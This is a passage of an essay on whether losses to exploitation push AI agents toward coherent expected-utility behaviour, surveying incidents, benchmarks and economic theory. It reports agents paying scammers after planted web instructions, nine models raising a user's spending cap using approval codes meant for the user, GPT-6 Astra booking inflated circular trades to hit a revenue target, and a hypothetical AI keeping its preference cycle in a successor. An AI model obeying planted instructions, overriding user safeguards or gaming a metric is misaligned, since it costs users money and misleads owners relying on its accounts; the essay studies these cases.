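Discounts were part of the problem. Customers talked Claude into handing out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some things away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because almost every customer was on the staff, Claude announced that it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again. It had the relevant facts by then, so the later discounts look more like the effect of social pressure than of a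 false belief. Philosophers would disagree about whether friendly nagging is manipulation.

Claude also lost value without anyone persuading it to. It bought a batch of metal cubes because customers were keen on them, quoted prices without checking what the cubes had cost, and sold them at a loss. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. Claude also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

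These mistakes fit none of the three kinds of loss, because nobody had studied Claude's habits, led it through a cycle of trades or told it anything untrue. But customers can learn to predict such mistakes. Once they know that Claude doesn't check costs, they can exploit its pricing strategy by ordering more cubes.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking costs and had to check prices before quoting them. The shop largely stopped losing money, though people could still talk Claude into bad deals.

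### Requests for payment

In 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small fee. Its researchers built a test agent with a web browser and a payment tool, told it to help programmers, and tried it on one of these sites with 26 language models. Four of the models made the payment. SC Media, a computer security news site, names them as Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

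It is unclear whether the scheme has worked outside the test. The scammers' wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site demands. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that such sites may ask for only $1 to $5 to stay within typical agents' spending limits and avoid making users suspicious. If he is right, some thefts may be too small for anyone to notice.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents on more familiar kinds of cheating. Some sellers charged again for data the agent had already bought, and some asked for more than the listed price. These two practices account for 112 of the 141 scams in the results. The models differed widely. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 adversarial tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for the same data, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times.

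An agent that pays twice ends up with the same data and less money, like the diner who got his mushroom slice back. But a buyer that wants both data and money has no reason to prefer paying for something it already owns, so Sonnet more likely believed the charge was due or didn't look at its receipts. The benchmark's recommendation is to check receipts and listed prices before each payment; making the agent's preferences more consistent wouldn't help.

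In a study at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of the ten models tested got around the spending policy a user had set for them and raised the cap, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). They could do this because they had access to the approval codes meant for the user. The study appears to be *I-HITL* (2026), which covers both attacks and ordinary requests that conflict with a cap.

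The nine models may therefore have raised the cap just to finish an ordinary purchase. If so, nobody manipulated the models, and the user may have got what they asked for. But the user has still lost a safeguard, which could cost them money when the agent next meets a dishonest seller.

### False awards and first offers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent looks for a restaurant or a contractor that meets certain requirements, asks the businesses' agents for details and pays for one of their offers. The customer's gain is

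U = V × F − P,

where V is what meeting the requirements is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets all the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. V is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a dish that costs $10 on average. Buying it for $9 at a restaurant with outdoor seating brings a gain of $20 − $9 = $11. Buying it for $9 at a restaurant without outdoor seating brings a loss of $9.

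To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses descriptions with false awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions. They counted how many of three payments went to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, though Gemini sent an average of 1.6 payments to the manipulative restaurant when its description contained the more aggressive planted instructions. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to a business that used planted instructions. False awards and reviews also worked well on the two small models.

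The researchers found another weakness, which involved no deception, in every model they tested. Agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. This saves time when the offers are equally good, and the customer loses value only when a later offer is better.

In a related test, increasing the number of businesses a search returned from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that with more businesses to choose from, the agents contacted more unsuitable ones and then accepted their early offers, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

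A seller who knew that a customer's agent takes the first acceptable offer could answer at once and charge more. This would be strategic exploitability, because the seller would be making a best response to a fixed strategy. The agent would overpay even if its preferences were consistent and its information about the seller was true. It would do better to wait for several offers and compare them.

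### Farms that sold too cheaply

Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had eight models each manage a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days in *CoffeeBench*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms: two farms that sold beans, a rival roaster that competed for them, and two retailers that sold the roasted coffee to consumers. Each firm tried to maximize its own net income. Sonnet also earned the most as the roaster, averaging $15,925. GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210. A simple program with fixed rules earned $3,163, more than three of the models did.

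Sonnet's lead came largely at the farms' expense. Its offers averaged 15% below the asking price, while the other models' offers were 2% to 9% below. The farms rejected more of Sonnet's offers but lowered their asking prices, and Sonnet ended up paying about $4 a kilo, while other models paid $5 to $7. The two farms together earned $3,100 in these runs, compared with $5,000 to $13,000 when other models ran the roaster. Sonnet also ran the farms, so it was losing to a copy of itself with a higher reasoning effort setting.

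This loss appears to come from bargaining strategy. The farms responded to low offers by cutting their prices, and the roaster kept making low offers. Sugiura and colleagues report no misconduct in these runs, but their evidence concerns dealings between the two roasters, so some messages to the farms may have been misleading. The farms' shortfall is not an exploitability score, because nobody knows what they would earn in equilibrium. With only two buyers, the farms also had little chance to sell to someone else, as they could have in a market with many roasters.

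Sugiura and colleagues also tested five models against weaker counterparts. In these 30-day runs, Qwen3.8-Flash managed the other five firms with its reasoning switched off.

| Model running the roaster | Income when Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other firms | Income when Qwen3.8-Flash runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4,324 | $7,920 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3,046 | $7,437 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,854 | $3,456 |
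| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1,122 | $1,168 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $740 | $783 |

The three strongest models earned roughly twice as much against the weaker firms, while the other two earned hardly any more. So a weak trader's losses may depend a good deal on which models it faces. The comparison doesn't show which firms the extra income came from, because suppliers, customers and the rival roaster all changed at once. Each figure is also an average of only three runs, which varied a lot.

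### Trades that went in a circle

In another experiment, both roasters were told that the board would replace them if they missed a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, and that no other measure counted. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they sold each other 30 kilos of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo, about 60 times the market price, so each booked $30,000 of revenue. Astra made such trades with another copy of itself in all three runs, with Kimi K3.1 Pro in all three and with Gemini 3.8 Flash in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused to make them.

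These trades resemble a money pump because the firms passed goods back and forth and ended up roughly where they started. But neither firm lost anything to the other, and both got what their instructions rewarded. The loser would be an owner or investor who relied on the accounts. Like the purchasing agent that cares about closing orders quickly and not about price, the roasters pursued a goal that didn't match their principal's interests, though here the principal had set that goal.

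The same kind of trade could also make a firm lose real sales. When their target was net income instead of revenue, two copies of Astra sold each other a kilo of raw beans for $12,000. One of them then turned away orders from both retailers, because filling them would have used up the kilo it had on its books at $12,000.

Sugiura and colleagues stopped the inflated trades under the revenue target by adding one sentence about an external audit to the prompt. The firms then tried to reach the badly chosen target by selling real coffee below cost, and the first roaster's average result fell from a profit of $187 to a loss of $2,065 for its owner.

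### The cases side by side

| Evidence | Date | System | Amount or rate | Who lost | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real loss | 4 May 2026 | Grok and Bankrbot | $155,000 to $200,000, of which 80% reportedly came back | Owner of Grok's wallet | Manipulation (planted instruction) |
| Real loss | Announced 19 May 2026 | Bankr | At least $170,000 from 14 wallets | Wallet owners, or Bankr once it repays them | Theft with an unconfirmed cause |
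| Real-money trial | 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 in *Project Vend* | About $200 | The shop's operators | Social pressure and unforced mistakes |
| Test | 2026 | 26 models, by Zscaler | 4 models paid | Nobody | Manipulation (planted instruction) |
| Test | 2026 | Models in *Agent Money Benchmark* | 141 scams, of which 112 were repeat charges or high prices | The tested buyers | Mostly manipulation (dishonest charges) |
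| Test | Reported November 2026 | 10 models, by Cornell Tech and Yale | 9 models raised a spending cap | Nobody | Loss of a safeguard |
| Simulation | 2025 | GPT-4o and two small models, by Bansal and colleagues | Often every payment | Simulated customers | Manipulation (planted instructions) |
| Simulation | 2025 | All models, by Bansal and colleagues | 60% to 100% of choices went to the first offer | Simulated customers, when a later offer was better | Exploitable strategy |
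| Simulation | 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 as farms, by Sugiura and colleagues | Earned $3,100 instead of $5,000 to $13,000 | Simulated farms | Bargaining strategy |
| Simulation | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra as both roasters, by Sugiura and colleagues | Inflated trades in 3 of 3 runs | Anyone relying on the accounts | Goal that differs from the principal's interests |

None of these cases is a money pump. Cyclic preferences don't explain even the repeat charges and the circular trades, which look most like money pumps.

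### What gets reported

A loss enters an incident database only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and it attracts some attention. The thefts from Bankr wallets met all these conditions. Blockchain transfers are public, Bankr announced both losses itself, and a chatbot giving away a large sum because of a tweet is newsworthy. The OECD's incident monitor collects its cases automatically from the news, according to the AI Incident Database, so it misses losses that journalists don't report.

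Suppose a customer's agent takes the first offer and pays $12 for a meal when a $9 offer would have arrived a minute later. The customer gets the meal and a correct receipt, but doesn't learn about the lower offer. A farmer in the position of the CoffeeBench farms would see a small profit in the books, but not that a firmer seller might have earned three times as much. Sugiura and colleagues could see the difference only because they had run the same market with other roasters.

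Inconsistent choices are even harder to spot. Each trade in a money pump looks reasonable by itself, so someone would have to examine several together, perhaps from different days and with different traders. Some language models give cyclic answers when researchers test their preferences, but if such a model lost a few dollars to a money pump, its trading history would look like ordinary activity. The lack of money pumps among these cases is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe from them. It could also mean that agents notice when they return to where they started, or that thieves have easier ways to make money.

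Published reports can also overstate losses. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the websites Zscaler found caused financial losses, although the payments in the scammers' wallet don't show that any agent had paid. Reports of the same theft can give different amounts. The AI Incident Database links to one report that puts the theft of 4 May at $200,000 and another at $150,000, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range. Anyone who adds up news reports without matching the dates could easily count one theft twice.

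Tests have their own bias, because researchers tend to choose failures they can score. They can easily check whether a planted instruction led to a payment. To recognize a bad bargain, they need to know what a better negotiator would have got, which usually means running the whole negotiation many times. Companies that sell protection against attacks also have a commercial reason to look for them, though Zscaler, one such company, found that 22 of 26 models didn't pay, which is fairly reassuring.

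### The most common and the most expensive

Of the three, manipulation has the most documented cases. It caused the only real theft whose cause is reasonably clear, and most of the payment tests measure it. When Wang and colleagues searched for the most profitable way to bargain with a language model, many of the tactics they found were also false claims.

Small losses on many trades could cost agents more in total than manipulation does. The two thefts from Bankr wallets come to about $370,000 before any refunds, using the higher estimate for the first and the lower limit for the second. Agents that overpaid by 1% would lose the same amount on purchases of $37 million. In CoffeeBench, Sonnet paid the farms at least a fifth less per kilo than other roasters did, though a real market with more buyers would probably have protected the farms.

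*Agent Money Benchmark* suggests that a careful buyer can lose much more through poor work than through dishonest sellers. It estimates how much of every $100 a model wastes when it spends equally on payment tasks and on research. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, wasting $21.00. Research that missed points in the grading accounted for $19.60 of this, and everything else for $1.40. The estimate depends on how the benchmark prices an incomplete answer, and a model that is easier to cheat would lose a larger share to dishonest sellers.

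One could also argue that manipulation will cost the most. An agent that makes a bad bargain loses at most what it agreed to pay, but an agent that follows a planted instruction can lose everything it is able to transfer. One web page can expose every agent that visits it to the same instruction. If firms give their agents access to larger accounts without stricter limits, a few thefts could cost more than years of slightly high prices.

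At present, bad bargains and unforced mistakes probably cost more in total than thefts, because they can happen in any transaction and nobody has to plan them. This is a guess, since there are no good figures for how much AI agents spend or overpay. A firm could estimate how much its own agent overpays by checking a random sample of purchases, rather than only those that led to a complaint. For each purchase, it could compare the price with the best offer available at the time to find bad bargains. It could also give the agent the same choice again with the options in a different order, which would reveal some of the inconsistencies that a trader could exploit.

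## Which losses push an agent toward expected-utility maximization

A firm that finds its AI agent has paid too much can give the agent a price list, cap its spending, retrain it or stop using it. Few of these changes would make the agent behave more like an expected-utility maximizer. A loss exerts coherence pressure if the learning, selection or redesign that follows it moves the agent toward coherence. That requires three things:

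1. The loss happens often enough, or costs enough, to matter.
2. Feedback from it reaches the agent's training or the people who design it.
3. The cheapest repair makes the agent's preferences or beliefs more coherent.

How easy a loss is to fix matters because training and design tend to stop at the first change that ends it. If an easy fix ends the loss but leaves the agent as incoherent as before, nobody has a reason to make a more thorough one.

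### The repair each loss calls for

AI agents probably make bad bargains often. They get feedback on these losses when training rewards results against strong opponents, but not when a customer never hears about the better offer. An agent can reduce the losses by playing less predictably or more cautiously, but this usually doesn't make it more coherent. For example, a player who always chose rock may already have been maximizing expected utility, since by Pearce's lemma any strategy that isn't strictly dominated is a best response to some belief about the opponent. If she loses £50 and starts choosing at random, she has switched from one coherent way of playing to another.

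There are exceptions. An agent becomes more coherent when it drops a strictly dominated strategy. The language models that Sobotka and colleagues tested would also become more coherent if training them to score points taught them to act on their beliefs about the opponent. But such training might just teach them habits that score well, without connecting their choices to their beliefs.

Manipulation has the most documented cases, and large thefts get attention. The usual fixes, such as blocking a suspect account, keeping a list of approved recipients or looking up prices, don't change the agent's preferences.

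Handling evidence better can make an agent's beliefs more coherent, though. Suppose a buyer thinks the going price is equally likely to be £40 or £60. A salesman says it is £60. She believes he would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the price is £60 rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. The salesman then repeats himself twice. If he would have done so whatever the price, the repetition is not new evidence, but if she counts each statement as fresh evidence, her probability rises to 8/9. Learning not to count the repetition makes her beliefs more coherent and protects her from this kind of manipulation.

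Clara, who bought the fake violins, could have avoided her loss just by correcting a false belief about how often the expert lied. Correcting it would not have made her any more coherent.

Money pumps bear most directly on preferences. But the diner can keep his three circular preferences and still stop his losses by refusing to deal with the waiter or by remembering past slices, much as Thornley's rule requires. Adopting a single consistent ranking may involve the least sacrifice only for an agent that keeps no record between conversations and would lose good trades by refusing them all.

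| Loss | Often enough? | Does feedback arrive? | Cheapest repair | More coherent afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable strategy | Probably, in bargaining | Yes, if training rewards results against strong opponents | Less predictable or more cautious play | Usually not |
| Manipulation | Yes | For large thefts, but seldom for small lies | Checking sources and authority | Sometimes, in beliefs |
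| Money pump | No known case among AI agents in use | Only if someone adds up the trades | Refusing trades, remembering past options or dropping a preference | Only if the agent drops a preference |

### People who went through a money pump

Economists have run money pumps on people. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews these experiments, which use a common mismatch between what people choose and how they price it. In a typical pair of bets, the safer one gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. On average they pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85.

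In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the long shot. In one of their experiments, people did this in 42.5% of cases and the reverse in only 3.1%, so random mistakes don't explain the pattern.

Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $5, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and then buys the safer bet from her for $3. She ends up with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

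In 1985, Berg and colleagues had people go through six pairs of bets twice. In one version, they pumped everyone who had reversed, once for each reversal, before the second round. The average number of reversals per person fell from 2.42 to 1.60 with the pump and from 1.89 to 1.68 without it. The pumped group started with more reversals, so part of its larger drop may be chance.

Chu and Chu (1990) tested the money pump alone. They asked 83 people, one at a time, to choose between two bets and name a fair price for each. Participants knew they would have to make any trade their answers committed them to. Anyone whose prices contradicted their choice lost money in a round of trades and then answered again about the same pair, until the contradiction was gone. On the first pair, 29 people contradicted themselves, and they took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Only five of those 29 contradicted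 themselves on the second pair, and none did on the third.

The people in this experiment did become more coherent, but few of them may have had cyclic preferences to begin with. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman examined 620 reversals by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum. According to Braga, only 10% of the reversals came from cyclic choices, while in 65.5% people had overpriced the long shot. They had priced it above the fixed sum but preferred the sum when asked to choose, so most people needed to correct a price rather than give up a preference.

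Chu and Chu's design also guaranteed the first two conditions. The pump followed every reversal, and the loss came within minutes of the answer that caused it. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007) that people seldom meet such an obvious pump outside confidence tricks. They think people avoid these tricks mainly by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. If so, the easiest way to avoid such losses in ordinary life doesn't require people to change their preferences.

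Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether the correction carries over to choices that nobody punishes. After people had faced market-like discipline in one setting, they also became more consistent in another, where the choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did so mainly by valuing the long shots less.

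Loomes and colleagues describe a 2007 follow-up by Cherry and Shogren in which just explaining the money pump with made-up examples had similar effects. Afterwards, people also tended to value unlikely prizes less in tasks that involved no choice between two bets. They may have learned a rule of thumb about long shots rather than that their choices and prices should agree. Valuing long shots less helps people who overprice them, but it would make anyone who had priced them correctly start to underprice them.

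In their own experiment, Loomes and colleagues let people trade repeatedly in markets without a money pump. The gap between the prices at which people would buy and sell shrank with experience, but preference reversals persisted.

Part of the reason may be that only some mistakes in a market lose money. Suppose a bet is worth £4 to a bidder, but she bids £6 in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the best rival bid is £5, she overpays by £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the best rival bid is £7, she doesn't win, and if it is £3, she gets the bet for less than it is worth to her. In both cases her mistake costs her nothing, so she has no reason to correct it.

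### When competing traders protect an inconsistent agent

Omohundro expected agents in a market to find each other's irrationalities and use them to take money. But competition between traders can limit how much they take. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who believes that an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. He can still buy it at the ordinary price because many people sell apples. If he believes that only one farm's apples will work, that farm can charge him far more.

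The same reasoning applies to preferences that change over time. Suppose Theo has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after, and a day with *c* units gives him satisfaction ln *c*. Today he ranks plans by

ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃),

so he gives the two later days equal weight. Tomorrow he will rank what is left by ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃, which favours tomorrow over the day after. He doesn't expect this change.

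A trader with no competitors offers Theo 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units in place of what he has. Theo finds this just as good and accepts. The next day, the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46, and Theo again finds the offer just as good.

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

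The lone trader leaves Theo with less food on all three days. If several traders compete for his business, they bid up their offers until he can exchange a unit on one day for a unit on another. His preferences still change as much as before, but he ends up with what he started with.

Laibson and Yariv prove a general version of this in *Safety in Markets* (2007). In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer goes through a series of trades that strictly reduces what he started with, whatever he believes about his own future behaviour. The theorem assumes that the value of consumption on one day doesn't depend on consumption on another. It covers preferences that change over time rather than fixed, circular ones like the diner's, though rival waiters would presumably undercut each other's fees too. Where competition works this well, inconsistent agents lose nothing to money pumps, so they have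 no such losses to learn from.

Even against a lone trader, Theo could protect himself by correctly predicting how he will change his mind. Laibson shows that Theo would then keep 3, 2 and 1. His preferences could still change from day to day.

Competition doesn't prevent every kind of harm. If Theo starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, competing traders also take him to 3, 2 and 1. He has as much food in total, so no one has pumped him, but the original plan was better by his own standards on each of the three days. Trading fees also weaken the protection. In an earlier version of the work, *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that these fees make Dutch books plausible only against agents that misjudge their own future behaviour.

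Borrowers often misjudge themselves in this way. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe lenders who offer a loan with two repayment schedules. The borrower chooses the loan because she expects to follow the quick schedule, but when the time comes she prefers to pay later, at a higher cost. Even though competition drives the lenders' profits to zero, she underestimates the loan's cost and borrows too much.

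### Bales's objections

The argument from exploitation begins with the premise that violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss. Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. (He thinks one probably does work against incomplete preferences, at least for the purpose of predicting behaviour, where Thornley disagrees.)

The closest thing to a money pump for continuity involves an agent that prefers £100 to £50, but prefers a certain £50 to any gamble between £100 and a disaster, however unlikely the disaster. It also prefers £99.99 to £50, so it prefers a certain £99.99 to the gamble. If it holds the gamble, it will pay a penny to make the £100 certain, whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a billion. This may be foolish, but the penny removes the risk of disaster, so the agent doesn't suffer a sure loss.

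A capable AI system might well violate continuity, for example by giving infinite weight to preventing infinite suffering. One response is to use a model of choice without continuity, though such a model may allow too many kinds of behavior to predict much. Bales takes more seriously the option of keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that exploitation would force agents to satisfy it.

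Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid exploitation. Company boards operate in highly competitive markets, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each director is consistent. The preferences of a democracy's successive governments can also be circular. Either these weaknesses do little harm or the institutions have advantages that make up for them. He adds that humans violate the axioms in ways that many other animals don't, perhaps because a richer view of the world creates more preferences that can conflict. He regards these comparisons as suggestive, not decisive.

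He argues mainly by weighing what an agent would gain from immunity against what it would have to give up. A weakness does no harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. For example, an agent's inconsistent preferences about a rare mineral put it in no danger if no one else has any of the mineral. Consistent preferences also wouldn't stop an adversary who can't run a money pump from using fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market instead.

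Making an agent maximize expected utility takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching it about finance. Exact maximization also takes too much computation if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, so the agent would have to approximate or distinguish fewer states.

An agent may also object to having its inconsistent preferences repaired. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to change one of these preferences, say by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor might then spend money to replace C with A, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse. If the original cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about, it has a reason to keep the cycle in its successor's preferences. This counts against Omohundro's expectation that a self-improving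 system would remove its own inconsistencies.

Even if the argument succeeded, it might not help us predict behaviour. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We can describe it as an expected-utility maximizer that likes bananas best at the first swap, carrots at the second and apples at the third. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so predicting that an agent will maximize expected utility rules out nothing unless we can say in advance what sort of utility function it will have. To do that, we need to know about the agent's goals, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Bales suggests that we could learn something about them by studying current training methods.

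He ends up claiming only that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems some way toward expected-utility maximization, mostly in situations that they are likely to face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

### A hospital that wastes money without an adversary

Much of Bales's case depends on the claim that people would rarely run money pumps. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, however, argues that inconsistent trade-offs waste resources even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. One of its examples is a hospital deciding how much to spend on saving a life.

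Suppose a hospital has a heart department that will spend up to £100,000 to save a patient and a burns department that will spend up to £30,000. Each department could save ten patients at £20,000 each, ten at £40,000 each and ten at £80,000 each.

| Cost of saving one patient | Heart patients saved now | Burns patients saved now | Heart patients saved under a better plan | Burns patients saved under a better plan |
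|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| £40,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| £80,000 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total spending | £1.4 million | £0.2 million | £1.0 million | £0.6 million |

The hospital now spends £1.6 million and saves 40 people. If it stopped paying for five of the £80,000 heart treatments, it could afford all ten of the £40,000 burns treatments and save 45 people for the same money. More generally, if one department turns away a patient it could save for less than the other spends to save someone, the hospital can save more lives by moving money between them. A hospital that has made all such improvements acts as if it put a single price on a life.

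This waste meets the three conditions better than any money pump. It recurs with every budget. Neither department would notice it from its own records, but a manager who compares costs across departments can find it, and so can a training process that rewards the total number of lives saved. The repair is also hard to avoid. The hospital never made a trade, so it can't solve the problem by refusing trades or remembering what it gave up, and has to bring the two limits together.

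Similar reasoning applies to small risks. Suppose a £30,000 treatment saves half the patients who get it, so it costs £60,000 per life saved. If a hospital rejects it as too uncertain but pays £80,000 for treatments that always work, it will save fewer people over hundreds of cases. Many small gambles on one budget therefore push the hospital toward maximizing the expected number of lives saved. They put little pressure on how the hospital treats a single enormous gamble, where good and bad luck can't even out.

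The hospital has wasted money only if it cares equally about all the lives it could save. If it also wants each department to have a fair share of the budget, a split that saves 40 lives may be better by its own standards than one that saves 45.

Bales accepts that an agent can lose value without an exploiter, but he thinks this supports only a limited immunity to such losses. An adversary could search for any weakness the agent has, including one that would otherwise never matter, whereas ordinary events expose only the inconsistencies that come up in the agent's own work.

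### Coherent at work, inconsistent elsewhere

The two departments waste money because they share a budget. If a donor had given the heart department funds that it couldn't pass on, the hospital couldn't use the difference between the limits to save more lives. The pressure toward expected-utility maximization exists only where money, time or another resource can be moved from one choice to another.

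Training on profit has similarly broad effects. An agent rewarded for a shop's total profit has reason to value a pound saved on delivery as much as a pound earned on sales. In *Project Vend*, Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, which an agent trained this way would have reason to stop doing. The objection that any behaviour fits some utility function is weaker here, because the reward specifies the utility function in advance. We can therefore test the claim that the agent maximizes expected profit by checking its accounts.

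But a reward for profit does not penalize an agent for preferring one joke to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, or for giving inconsistent answers about whom a runaway car should hit. Bales suggests that AI systems may come to act like expected-utility maximizers only in the situations they are most likely to encounter. With current methods, those situations would presumably resemble the training environment. Even there, training can fail to produce this behavior fully, as Buchanan and Foster found when they fine-tuned a model to choose among portfolios.

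There is some reason to expect coherence to spread further. The people Cherry and colleagues tested applied a lesson about bets to hypothetical encounters with wildlife. A language model uses much the same network for everything it does, so a correction in one task could affect others. But the lesson people carried over seems to have been a lower opinion of long shots, and a model could likewise apply a habit learned from trading where it doesn't belong.

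One could test this by rewarding a language model for profit in a market where some traders run money pumps, and comparing its choices among portfolios, jokes and appointments before and after training. If its preference cycles disappeared only in the market, the training would have made it a better trader without making its other preferences consistent. Training a second model in the same market without the money pumps would show whether the pumps or the pursuit of profit had removed the cycles.
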